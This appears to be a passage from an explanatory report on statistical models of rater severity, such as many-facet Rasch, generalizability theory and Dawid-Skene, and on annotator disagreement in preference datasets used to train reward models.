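In the original Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, a person's chance of answering a test question correctly depends on their ability minus the question's difficulty. In 1989 Linacre published an extension for tests that raters score, which also subtracts the rater's severity. It is called many-facet because it has a term for each thing that affects the score, such as the item and the rater:

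log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = item quality − rater severity − threshold_k

P_k is the probability that the rater gives score k, and P_(k−1) is the probability of the next score down. The left side is the log-odds of the higher score, in units called logits. The threshold is how hard it is to get from k − 1 to k, and is the same for every rater. If a rubric has several criteria, the model also subtracts the difficulty of the criterion being scored.

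Suppose the only scores are pass and fail, the threshold is 0 and an item's quality is +1. For a lenient rater with a severity of −1, the log-odds of a pass are 1 − (−1) = 2, a probability of 0.88. For a strict rater with a severity of +1, the log-odds are 1 − 1 = 0, a probability of 0.50. If the item's quality were +4, the probabilities would be 0.99 and 0.95, so severity affects the chance of a pass most when an item is borderline.

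Researchers can estimate the gap between these raters without knowing the quality of any item, as long as both raters judge some of the same ones. Suppose they disagree on 100 items, each passed by one rater and failed by the other. An item's quality raises both raters' log-odds of passing it equally, so it cancels out when we compare them. The odds that the lenient rater gave the pass therefore depend only on the gap in severity. If the lenient rater gave 88 of the 100 passes, the odds are 88 to 12, or about 7.3 to 1, and the estimated gap is the natural log of those odds, about 2 logits.

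The model allows raters to differ. Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)*, which documents a program for fitting the model, describes each rater as an independent expert and not a "scoring machine". But the model assumes that items differ along a single dimension of quality and that each rater's severity is the same for every item. Researchers check these assumptions by comparing each score with the model's prediction. A rater's fit statistic is about 1 if the scores vary as much as predicted, and higher if they are more erratic than predicted.

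Eckes (2009), in the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement*, applied the model to 307 essays from a test of German as a foreign language. Two of the 18 raters scored each essay on three criteria, using four levels. All the raters were specialists trained in the scoring guidelines, but their severities still ranged over 4.64 logits. If the severest rater were equally likely to choose either of two neighbouring levels for an essay, the most lenient would choose the higher 99% of the time.

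One examinee was scored by the two severest raters. The raters' scores averaged 4.33, which rounds to level 4. The model estimated that a rater of average severity would have given 4.84, which rounds to level 5, the highest. Another examinee got one of the severest raters and one of the most lenient. These raters' overall verdicts were two levels apart, but the errors cancelled out, and the average of 3.83 was close to the adjusted score of 3.88. Adjusting for severity would have changed the final level of 53 examinees (17.3%), lowering 41 and raising 12.

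Eckes describes these 53 as possible misclassifications, but the study has no outside evidence that the adjusted levels were more accurate. An adjusted score is what this panel's average rater would have given, so if the whole panel was too harsh, the adjusted scores are too harsh as well. Eckes suggests correcting this with benchmark ratings. The adjustment still helps in deciding which raters to trust. The two most severe raters had the joint-highest weighted kappa (0.67) of the 14 pairs he compared because they were harsh in the same way, so a manager who chose raters by their agreement would have kept both.

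Severity had less effect on results in PACES, a British examination for physicians in which two examiners watch the same candidate with the same patient and mark independently. McManus, Thompson and Mollon (2006), in *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')*, analysed 142,030 marks given by 1,259 examiners to 10,145 candidates. Of the variance that their model attributed to candidates, examiners or tasks, 87% came from candidates, 12% from examiners and 1% from tasks. Adjusting the marks for severity would have changed a fail to a pass for 2.6% of all candidates and a pass to a fail for 1.5%.

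The effect was probably smaller partly because each PACES candidate received 14 marks from ten examiners, so harsh and lenient marks often balanced out, while most of the essays had only two raters. The exam also had a single pass mark, while the essays had three boundaries between levels that an adjustment could cross. Severity can account for a much larger share of the variance in scores. *Inter-rater reliability in clinical assessments* cites a test of communication skills in which examiners' severity accounted for 44% and students' ability for only 10.3%.

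Researchers also apply the model to ratings of text that computers produce, such as the summaries in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026).

### Why raters have to score some of the same items

Suppose raters 1 and 2 score one set of answers to tenants, raters 3 and 4 score another, and the second set gets lower scores. The model subtracts severity from quality, so adding 1 to the quality of every answer in the second set and 1 to the severity of both its raters would leave every predicted probability unchanged. Stricter raters and worse answers therefore explain the data equally well, and collecting more scores in the same arrangement wouldn't distinguish between them.

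Overlap between the sets solves the problem, even if it is indirect. If raters A and B share some items, and B and C share others, the model can compare A with C. In Eckes's example of four raters and ten examinees, the model can put everyone on the same scale if all four raters score one examinee and each of the other nine has a single rater. It can't if raters 1 and 2 both score one group of examinees and raters 3 and 4 both score the rest, even though this produces more scores.

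The German test had a rater whose only job was to provide such links, by rescoring two essays from each of the other 17 raters. Without this rater, the panel would have split into three groups that nobody could compare. In PACES, examiners who worked at different centres on different occasions provided the links. Data from only the last two rounds of the exam fell into 19 separate groups, but each set of three rounds that McManus and colleagues tried was connected.

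The same approach works for large labelling projects. In the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, 11,143 people rated 50,070 social media comments, too many for each person to rate them all. The original scale was built on 70 reference comments, each with more than 200 annotations (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026, *Rating the Raters*).

Even when links allow raters to be compared, estimates of their severity are imprecise if each has judged few candidates. In PACES, the standard error of an examiner's severity was about 0.19 logits after 50 candidates and 0.07 after 400, while the standard deviation among examiners was 0.33. So an examiner who looks one standard deviation stricter than average after 50 candidates could quite easily be average.

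If items are assigned at random, raters' average scores can be compared even when no two raters score the same item, as in the study of disability examiners by Maestas and colleagues. Labelling firms could do the same, but they would need many items per rater because chance affects which items each rater gets, whereas two raters who score the same item can be compared directly.

### Generalizability theory

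Sometimes an organisation only needs to know how much rater differences affect its scores and how many raters to use, not which raters are strict. It can estimate both with generalizability theory, which involves splitting the variance in scores by source, much as Clancy and colleagues split the variance in judges' sentences. In the simplest case every rater scores every item, and each score is the sum of an overall average, an item effect, a rater effect and a remainder.

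Suppose the variance is 0.50 for items, 0.20 for raters and 0.30 for the remainder. The theory has one coefficient for ranking items and another for absolute scores, and only the second counts severity as error. In this simple case they are the same as the intraclass correlations for consistency and absolute agreement. If n is the number of raters whose scores are averaged, the formulas are:

Ranking = item variance / (item variance + remainder / n)

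Absolute = item variance / (item variance + (rater variance + remainder) / n)

| Raters | Ranking | Absolute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

Each extra rater adds less than the one before. The ranking column applies only if the same raters score all the items. Many labelling projects instead give each item a different group of raters. With groups of three, some items will get stricter groups than others, and the coefficient for ranking falls from 0.83 to 0.75.

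Generalizability theory is more useful when there are other sources of error besides raters. NCME's *Introduction to Generalizability Theory* (2025), a set of teaching slides, gives an example in which two raters score each person on three tasks. The variance between people is 0.25, and the error is 0.09 for ranking and 0.12 for absolute scores, which gives coefficients of 0.74 and 0.68. The largest part of the error, 0.05, comes from people doing better on some tasks than on others. Raters ranking people differently accounts for only 0.02, so adding tasks would probably improve the scores more than adding raters. *Generalizability theory and example* analyses a real assessment where this pattern was much stronger. The variance from people doing better on some tasks was 0.493, compared with 0.298 for overall differences between people.

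These calculations treat the raters as a random sample from a large pool of people who could have done the job. If a firm tests its four best raters and then hires forty others, the coefficients may be too high. The method also doesn't identify which raters are strict, so it can't be used to correct an individual score. Unless raters score the same items more than once, the remainder mixes pattern differences with occasion differences and slips.

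### The Dawid-Skene model

Many labels are categories rather than scores, and a rater may confuse some categories more than others. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) addresses medical records in which several people may record different answers about one patient and nobody knows the true answer. Its model estimates the true answers and each rater's error rates together.

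Every rater has a table of error rates, called a confusion matrix. For each true category, it gives the probability that the rater will record each possible label. If the question is whether an answer contains dangerous advice, two numbers are enough: how often the rater flags dangerous answers and how often they flag safe ones. A rater who flags too readily will catch most dangerous answers but also flag many safe ones. With five categories, each rater has 20 separate error rates, so the model needs many labels from each rater.

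If we had the true categories, we could count each rater's errors, and if we had the error rates, we could work out the most likely categories. The EM (expectation-maximisation) algorithm gets around this by alternating between the two:

1. Start with a guess about each item, such as the share of its raters who chose each category.
2. Treat these shares as probabilities, and calculate how common each category is and how often each rater confuses one category with another.
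3. Use those rates to recalculate the probabilities for each item. For each category, multiply its overall frequency by the probability that each rater would have given the label they gave. Then scale the results so that they add up to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

For example, suppose the current estimates are that 20% of answers are dangerous, that rater A flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 2% of the safe ones, and that raters B and C each flag 50% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the safe ones. If A flags an answer and B and C don't, step 3 gives 0.20 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.045 for "dangerous" and 0.80 × 0.02 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.014 for "safe". The probability that the answer is dangerous is 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.014), or about 76%, even though a majority called it safe. In the next round of step 2, this answer counts as 0.76 of a dangerous answer that B and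 C missed and 0.24 of a safe answer that A wrongly flagged.

Agreement between raters contains some information about their accuracy, even when the true answers are unknown. Suppose three raters answer yes or no, make mistakes independently, and are as accurate on yes items as on no items. A and B agree on 74% of items, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. If all three are right more than half the time, the only accuracies that fit are 90% for A, 80% for B and 70% for C. With these accuracies, A and B are both right on 72% of items and both wrong on 2%, which gives their 74% agreement. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreement, so researchers have to assume that raters are mostly right.

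Dawid and Skene called the algorithm a "slow but sure" way to get their estimates. According to *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021), nobody at the time knew whether it would converge or whether the data determined a unique answer. Later researchers proved that the answer is unique under certain conditions, first for special cases such as yes-or-no labels where every rater labels every item.

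*Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) explains the model's key assumption that raters' labels are independent of one another once the true category is known. This assumption fails when raters share a false belief, like the one about withholding rent. If B and C share that belief and A knows the law, the model may estimate that B and C are accurate and A is unreliable. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the model over majority voting when raters have different patterns of error, but the model can't correct errors that most raters share.

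The basic model also treats every item in a category as equally difficult. An extension called GLAD sets the probability of a correct label at 1/(1 + e^(−ab)), where a is the rater's ability and b is how easy the item is. A rater with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with an easiness of 1, but only 62% of the time on an item with an easiness of 0.25. A careful rater is therefore less likely to look unreliable because they got difficult items.

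### Halo, central tendency and drift

A single severity figure doesn't describe every way a rater can depart from a rubric. *Detecting and measuring rater effects using many-facet Rasch measurement* (Myford and Wolfe, 2003) covers five effects: severity, central tendency, randomness, halo, and greater severity with some groups than others.

A halo effect occurs when a rater's general impression, or their opinion of one quality, influences their scores for other qualities. *The sights and insights of examiners in objective structured clinical examinations* gives the example of an examiner whose view of a student's communication affects the student's marks in other areas. Scores for three qualities may then contain little more information than a single score. Central tendency occurs when a rater avoids the ends of the scale, so excellent and terrible answers both get middle scores.

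Both effects make a rater's scores less variable than the model predicts, so the fit statistic tends to fall below 1. One of the German raters had a value of 0.75, which Eckes calls a slight tendency in this direction. He points out that a low value can also occur when two insecure raters consult each other, or when one imitates the other to avoid a penalty for disagreeing. Because the model is fitted to the panel's own scores, the statistic may also miss a halo effect that all the raters share.

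Drift is a change in a rater's severity over time. The standard many-facet model gives each rater a single severity. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) criticises such models because raters may change during an assessment and a rating may depend on the items just before it. A simpler remedy, which Eckes credits to Linacre, is to enter a rater as two separate raters, one before retraining and one after. Each then needs its own links to the other raters.

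In PACES, severity seems to have been fairly stable. McManus and colleagues estimated it separately for an earlier and a later period, with different candidates and different pairs of examiners. For the 749 examiners who worked in both periods, the two estimates had a correlation of 0.46. The correlation was 0.60 for the 157 who had examined at least 200 candidates and only 0.13 for the 47 who had examined the fewest. Much of the apparent change is therefore due to imprecise estimates, which would have kept the correlation well below 1 even if nobody's severity had changed. The researchers consider 0.60 compatible with the precision of their estimates. Because these figures compare long periods, they would not show short-term changes, such as an examiner becoming harsher every afternoon.

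### When a minority reading counts as error

The main objection to these models is that they usually assume each item has one true value. The many-facet model has a single quality figure, Dawid and Skene's has a single true category, and generalizability theory uses the average score an item would get from all possible raters. A rater who departs from this value for a good reason therefore looks much like a careless one.

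Trained raters read criteria differently. Eckes found that experienced language examiners fell into types with different priorities. Some concentrated on vocabulary and syntax, while others gave significantly more weight to correctness or fluency. The rubric may permit either emphasis. A severity adjustment only raises or lowers all of a rater's scores, so it can correct for a rater who is harsh or lenient overall, but not for one who weighs the criteria differently.

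The Dawid-Skene model can make the majority's reading of a rubric look certain. Suppose ten raters judge whether a ready-to-send letter with no explanation is helpful. Seven say no, because they think a helpful answer must explain the law, and three say yes, because they think it must be ready to use. If the model has estimated that half of all answers are helpful, that each of the seven is 90% accurate and that each of the three is 60% accurate, it puts the odds against the letter being helpful at more than a million to one. The odds are so extreme because the model treats the seven labels as independent evidence, when they may all follow from one shared reading of "helpful". The disagreement also lowers the three raters' estimated accuracy, so their labels will count for less on other items.

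How serious this is depends on whether the organisation wants to know what a range of people find helpful or has already decided that helpful answers must explain the law. The labels are the same in both cases, so the organisation can't use the models to make that decision.

Researchers can use the models to look for minority readings instead of just discounting them. Sachdeva and Boudol stress that in the Rasch tradition, poor fit is information about the items, the raters or the quality being measured, not a reason to adjust the model until it fits. In PACES, for example, only three examiners had fit statistics above 2, but many candidates did. McManus and colleagues think this is because some doctors are good at cardiology and poor at neurology, or the reverse, so a single figure for ability describes them badly.

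The model can also include a term for how a rater treats a particular kind of item. If a rater has scored 50 letters and 50 explanations, for example, the model can estimate whether they are consistently more generous to letters. If they are 1 logit more lenient with letters, and as predictable as other raters once the model allows for that, they are probably interpreting the rubric differently rather than clicking at random. A term for every combination of rater and item would not help, because with only one label per combination, nobody can tell a considered judgment from a slip.

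## Do the labels used to train reward models show the same divergence?

To study individual raters, researchers need several labels for the same item and a record of who gave each one. Preference datasets often lack both. Xu and colleagues point out that the major public datasets either have one annotator per item or combine several annotators' labels into one, so any disagreement is not visible in the finished data. Evidence of disagreement comes from checks that developers ran while collecting labels, and from datasets that kept every label.

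### Agreement in early preference data

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI asked labellers to choose the better of two summaries, and its researchers judged some of the same pairs. In the data that trained the reward model, labellers' choices matched the researchers' 73% of the time on average, give or take 3 points. Random choices would have matched 50% of the time, because the comparison left out pairs where either the labeller or the researcher was indifferent.

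The researchers also often disagreed with one another. They made the same choice about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs, where one model had written both summaries, and about 80% of the time on the easiest, where a person had written one of them. A labeller who matched a researcher 73% of the time therefore agreed with them about as often as another researcher would have. Agreement rose to about 95% on pairs the researchers had discussed, but those judgments were no longer independent.

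Taking the majority choice of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If each labeller had an independent 72% chance of agreeing with the researchers on every pair, the majority would have agreed with them about 81% of the time. The smaller gain suggests that labellers tended to disagree with the researchers on the same pairs, so adding more labellers would help less than this calculation implies.

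OpenAI then moved from summaries to general requests in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The labellers for that paper agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). OpenAI had chosen them partly because they agreed with its researchers, so a random group given the same instructions might have agreed less. The survey also reports that OpenAI had tried to reduce disagreement in the summary project by keeping researchers in close contact with labellers.

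Anthropic gave its crowdworkers more freedom. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the workers chose the "more helpful and honest" of two responses, with a reminder that lying isn't helpful. In a separate task, they tried to provoke harmful responses and chose the more harmful one. Anthropic selected workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations. When it later checked their choices, its average agreement with them was about 63%, which it called poor.

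*Safe RLHF* (2023) gives better evidence of how the question itself affects agreement. Its crowdworkers normally judged helpfulness and safety separately, and agreed 69.0% of the time on which response was more helpful and 66.5% on which was safer. When crowdworkers gave one overall preference instead, under an otherwise identical procedure, agreement fell to 61.7%. People who agree that one response is safer and the other more helpful can still disagree about which quality matters more, and the overall question makes each of them decide. Asking about each quality separately leaves that decision to the developer, who can set the balance during training.

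If chance agreement is 50% in each case, we can convert these rates to the same scale as kappa:

| Labels | Agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | 73% | 0.46 |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | 63% | 0.26 |
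| *Safe RLHF*, helpfulness only | 69.0% | 0.38 |
| *Safe RLHF*, safety only | 66.5% | 0.33 |
| *Safe RLHF*, overall preference | 61.7% | 0.23 |

These values are similar to the kappas for major depression and schizophrenia in the DSM-5 field trials, although the psychiatrists had detailed criteria and some of these annotators had only a sentence or two of instructions. The differences between rows don't show which instructions were better, because the tasks differed and some pairs are much harder to judge than others.

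Hiring better-qualified people doesn't necessarily remove the disagreement. *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, recruited native English speakers with university degrees and near-perfect approval ratings from earlier jobs. Four annotators judged each pair of responses. On average, an annotator agreed with the others 67.0% of the time, and the rate ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across 11 kinds of task. *HREF* used these labels to evaluate models rather than train them, but its annotators did the same sort of work as people who label data for reward models.

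### Labels made under detailed guidelines

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gave their annotators the most detailed guidance. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, they collected public preference pairs and had people recheck some of them. Language models first drafted notes on each pair, covering the type of task, whether the choice was objective, how controversial it was, the qualities a good response should have, and how to decide between the two responses. Each pair therefore had something like its own rubric. Annotators also followed a general protocol that required them to use a search engine to check facts and let them consult language models, as long as they made the final decision themselves.

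To test the process, the researchers had some of the verified pairs labelled again in four ways and measured how often the new labels matched the originals.

| How the pairs were labelled again | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| People without language models | 81% | 76% |
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| Language models and people | 87% | 77% |
| Language models and people, with similar labelled pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |

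People working without language models gave a different label to about one objective pair in five. Some of these differences were probably errors, because few people can check every piece of code or mathematics unaided. Adding language models raised agreement by 6 points on objective pairs but only 1 point on subjective pairs. This is roughly what we would expect if the models corrected factual mistakes without changing what people valued in a response.

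Even 76% may overstate how well people agree on subjective pairs in general, because annotators prioritized objective and uncontroversial pairs and discarded any they couldn't decide. In some of the ambiguous cases, a user had asked something vague and both responses requested clarification in slightly different words. The figures also don't separate disagreement between two people from one person giving a different answer the second time.

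Liu and colleagues also compared reward models trained on labels from annotators given different amounts of guidance. The starting model had an average benchmark score of 71.0. Training on labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised it to 71.4. The score was 72.1 when annotators also had the notes, and 74.2 when they followed the full protocol, including external tools. The annotators labelled a different set of pairs each time, and the researchers had found that the choice of set alone could change the score by up to 0.6 points. The 0.7-point gain from adding the notes is therefore uncertain, but the further 2.1-point gain from the full protocol is harder to attribute to the choice of set.

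Liu and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of this kind of guidance. Their annotators followed a prepared list of desirable qualities instead of giving their own preferences, so the labels may not reflect minority preferences well. For example, if the guidance is to keep an answer to a tenant brief, annotators who would rather have a full explanation are still supposed to choose the brief answer. Annotators may then agree more even though what they would want as users hasn't changed.

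### When several people label the same pair

Zhang and colleagues obtained every annotator's label for two datasets. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses, marking one response as slightly or significantly better or calling the pair a tie. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five people scored each response for overall helpfulness. The standard release of HelpSteer2 left out examples with high disagreement, but Zhang and colleagues included them.

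*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang et al., 2024) counts a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one of them had a significant preference. By this measure, preferences diverged on about 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Agreement between annotators, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

These percentages aren't directly comparable with the agreement rates for two people, because each extra annotator adds another chance of disagreement. If each annotator independently has a 90% chance of choosing the more popular response, two annotators will agree on 82% of pairs of responses, but four will be unanimous on only about 66%.

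MultiPref looks more divided than HelpSteer2 on both measures, but a larger share of HelpSteer2 pairs had strong disagreement. In 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs and 11% of MultiPref pairs, some annotators significantly preferred one response while others significantly preferred the other. This gap may exist because the two datasets define a significant preference differently. MultiPref annotators had to call one response significantly better, while HelpSteer2 annotators only had to score the two responses at least two points apart.

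### What were the annotators disagreeing about?

Zhang and colleagues read 100 pairs with diverging preferences from each dataset and identified ten causes of the divergence, which they sorted into four groups. A pair could have more than one cause, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Group | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The prompt has more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
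| Style | Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Whether the model is capable of the task | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
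| Errors | False statements or other faults in a response | 14% | 24% |

Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. For example, when a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one response went through the things to consider in 356 words, and another said in 53 words that it depends on the person. Annotators are well known to favour longer responses on average, but Zhang and colleagues found that individuals often disagree about how much detail they want. A dataset can therefore have an overall bias towards long answers even though many of its annotators prefer short ones.

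Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from "individual predilections rather than annotator errors". The examples partly support this, since it is easy to see why sensible people would disagree about the necklace answers. But the researchers reached this conclusion by reading the pairs and inferring what the annotators were thinking. Almost any two responses differ in length or format, so a researcher can usually find a stylistic reason for a disagreement, even one caused by a misclick. The error category covers mistakes in the responses, and annotators' slips leave no sign in the text. Having annotators judge some pairs twice would have shown how stable their preferences were.

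The researchers didn't always agree on the causes either. Three of them classified 50 new pairs from each dataset. Kappa, which counted two researchers as agreeing only if they listed exactly the same causes, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, which gave partial credit for overlapping lists, was 0.68 and 0.62. This is reasonable agreement for a task with ten overlapping categories, but it makes small differences between the percentages unreliable.

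### How do reward models treat divided pairs?

Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models give two responses similar scores when annotators disagree about which is better. They trained models on each dataset, some on the majority's choice for each pair and others on every annotator's label, and tried them on 500 held-out pairs. Both kinds of model favoured one response about as strongly when annotators were divided as when they agreed.

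One model was trained to predict HelpSteer2's scores directly. On pairs where annotators agreed on the better response, it scored the two responses 1.57 points apart on average. The gap was 1.34 on strongly divided pairs and 0.86 on pairs that most annotators had called a tie. The model therefore treated strong disagreement more like agreement than like a tie.

The researchers also tested whether the size of the gap could identify individual divided pairs. Given one strongly divided pair and one agreed pair, guessing that the pair with the smaller gap is the divided one would be right less often than choosing at random, which is right half the time. With gaps from a Bradley-Terry model trained on majority choices, the guess would be right 46% of the time in MultiPref and 48% in HelpSteer2. Training on every label gave 44% and 49%. A developer therefore can't find the divided pairs in a large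 dataset by looking for close scores.

Two large reward models released by other developers did no better on MultiPref, scoring 49% and 40%. The one that scored 49%, an earlier model in the Skywork series, also tended to pick a clear winner when most annotators had called the pair a tie. On those pairs, it gave its favoured response an average 76% chance of being preferred, compared with 84% on pairs where annotators agreed on a winner.

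Reward models can better detect when a pair of responses divides annotators if they predict how widely people's scores for each response will vary, as well as the average score. Zhang and colleagues trained such models, which picked out the divided pair 58% to 65% of the time. This is better than guessing but still misses many divided pairs. On MultiPref, the best design also predicted annotators' choices as accurately as the standard model, at about 66%.

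The AI judge that Zhang and colleagues tested also tended to pick a winner where people disagreed. In MultiPref, it chose one response over the other in 73.8% of diverging pairs and 73.1% of agreed pairs. In HelpSteer2, it did so less often for diverging pairs (57.3%) than for agreed pairs (64.6%).

### Comparing labels with a list of principles

Most preference datasets don't have several labels per pair, so researchers look for inconsistency in other ways. Buyl and colleagues compared labels with 21 principles from an earlier project that drew on public views about how chatbots should behave. These included "be helpful", "reject cruelty" and "protect free speech". They used GPT-4o to judge which response in each pair followed each principle better, or whether neither did. They then sorted the pairs into consensus, conflict and indifference, as defined earlier.

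The principles studied conflicted in only 15% to 20% of pairs in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, the dataset Anthropic built with its crowdworkers, and in PKU-SafeRLHF, from the Safe RLHF project. Annotators had to weigh one of these principles against another only in those pairs. The rest were cases of consensus or indifference.

Even when the principles agreed on which response was better, human annotators often chose the other one. They did so in 28.9% of such pairs in HH-RLHF and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. PKU-SafeRLHF also has separate labels for helpfulness and safety, and annotators went against the consensus in 20.0% of cases for helpfulness and 14.0% for safety. Buyl and colleagues call such choices arbitrary and argue that they show a lack of consistent principles behind the labels.

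"Arbitrary" is too strong, because the annotators weren't working from these 21 principles. Neither dataset came with a complete list of its principles, so the researchers chose one afterwards. Their definition of consensus is also quite weak. If one principle favours a response and the other 20 favour neither, that counts as a consensus, and an annotator who chose the other response for a good reason counts as arbitrary.

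GPT-4o's judgments are another source of uncertainty, because it may have differed from the annotators on questions such as whether a response is cruel. When the researchers asked GPT-4o for its overall preference, it went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, but this mainly shows that it agreed with itself. Two other language models, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, went against the consensus in 15.6% and 9.3% of cases in HH-RLHF, so some of the 28.9% probably comes from how GPT-4o applied the principles.

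The reward models that the researchers trained on HH-RLHF went against the consensus in about 22% to 23% of cases, less often than the human labels did. Some of the human departures may have been slips or passing moods, with no pattern for a model to learn. Most of the departures remained, though, so the annotators may have shared some views that GPT-4o didn't.

### Do reward models learn the annotators' priorities?

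Buyl and colleagues used the conflicting pairs to work out which principles took priority in the labels. For every two principles, they counted how often the label agreed with each one when the two conflicted. They then gave each principle a weight, using the formula that the Bradley-Terry model applies to responses.

In HH-RLHF, the highest weights went to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty, though no principle took priority in every conflict. Being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech ranked near the bottom, which makes sense for data about avoiding harm.

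The researchers then ranked the principles by weight for the human labels and for each model, and calculated the percentage of pairs of principles that each model's ranking put in a different order from the human ranking. Identical rankings score 0%, reversed rankings score 100%, and unrelated rankings would score about 50%.

| Model compared with the human labels | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
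| Llama-3 reward model trained on the dataset | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Mistral reward model trained on the dataset | 20.5% | 16.1% |
| Most downloaded reward model for the dataset | 28.4% | 36.3% |
| Llama-3 chatbot trained with a reward model | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| Mistral chatbot trained with a reward model | 43.9% | 48.2% |

The reward models reproduced the annotators' priorities fairly closely. The model and the labels ordered 14.3% of the pairs of principles differently, or about 30 of the 210 pairs that 21 principles form. By comparison, the separate helpfulness and safety labels in PKU-SafeRLHF differed from the overall human labels by 25.6% and 32.1%. The most downloaded models matched the annotators' priorities less closely, probably because their developers had also trained them on other data.

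The chatbots trained with these reward models had quite different priorities. Buyl and colleagues see this as a sign that the training failed to pass on the annotators' judgment. But they measured a chatbot's priorities by asking it which of two responses was better, and a small model may be poor at that even if its own answers have improved. The same Llama-3 model scored 69.0% on HH-RLHF before the training, so its choices already hardly matched the human labels. The result is stronger evidence of how these models judge responses than of how they would write them.

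These rankings describe the labels as if one person had given them all. One example is the earlier rubric line about giving immediate steps and referring legal questions to a professional. If half of the annotators always put the immediate steps first and the other half always put the referral first, each principle will take priority in half of the conflicts. The result would be the same if every annotator chose at random. A reward model could reproduce either set of labels equally well, but only the first contains large, stable differences between annotators.

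### What do these labels show about a single rubric?

Preference data contains a lot of disagreement, but much of it isn't about how to apply a rubric. MultiPref's annotators chose the response they preferred, so if one chose the short necklace answer and another chose the long one, both followed the instructions and had different tastes. HelpSteer2's annotators rated overall helpfulness, so the same two people could disagree because they read "helpful" differently. The recorded labels might be identical in the two datasets, even though clearer instructions could resolve the disagreement in HelpSteer2 and would change the question in MultiPref.

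Safe RLHF and Skywork-Reward-V2 come closer to testing how a rubric affects agreement. In Safe RLHF, agreement changed by 5 to 7 points when the researchers replaced two narrow questions with a broad one, so the wording must have contributed to the disagreement. In Skywork-Reward-V2, people without language models gave a different label to 24% of subjective pairs, even though the protocol was built around a guideline for each pair. Specific instructions therefore seem to reduce disagreement without eliminating it, although neither study tested the same rubric at several levels of detail.

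Xu and colleagues cite an analysis which found that developers of major models almost stopped reporting their annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022. This makes it hard to know whether commercial labelling now resembles the loose early projects or the tightly controlled recent one, so the published agreement rates may be a poor guide to the labels behind current chatbots.

### Can the data identify individual raters?

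A rater's severity largely cancels out when they compare two responses, but it may still slightly affect the comparison. Some MultiPref annotators may have called responses "significantly" better more readily than others, or avoided ties. These habits affect how strong a preference looks, but can't reverse it.

Scores such as HelpSteer2's keep more information about severity. Xu and colleagues note that HelpSteer2's developers first released only average scores and later released the individual ones. About 1,000 annotators labelled roughly 75 examples each. In the PACES examination, 50 candidates were too few to measure an examiner's severity precisely, so severity estimates for many HelpSteer2 annotators would probably be rough. MultiPref's 189 annotators labelled about 225 examples each, so it is better suited to finding stable differences in what individuals prefer.

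*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested for stable differences between annotators on other kinds of language task. In one dataset, four annotators decided whether the first sentence in a pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each decision in writing. Kappa between any two of them was only 0.31 to 0.41. One annotator chose "neither" more often than the others did, and another chose "contradiction" more often than the others did.

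Chen and colleagues tested whether the differences in how annotators explained their decisions were due to chance. They shuffled the annotators' names within each item 5,000 times, leaving the sentences and explanations unchanged. The real differences between annotators were much larger than the shuffled ones. The researchers then trained a classifier to identify which annotator had produced a label and explanation. It was right about 57% of the time from a single example and 96% from an average of 50, compared with 25% for guessing.

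This suggests that individual habits can be very consistent even when a single judgment shows little sign of them. It also means a labelling firm would need dozens of judgments from each person to see them clearly. But the classifier had the written explanations as well as the labels, so it could have recognised people partly by how they wrote. For example, one annotator wrote longer explanations than the others, which someone can do without interpreting the task differently.

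## What does disagreement among raters do to a reward model?

Developers usually train a reward model without identifying who gave each label, but raters' habits can still affect the model through the labels. Differences in severity often cancel out, random slips weaken what the model learns, and different readings of the rubric can change which answer the model scores higher.

### When does severity cancel out?

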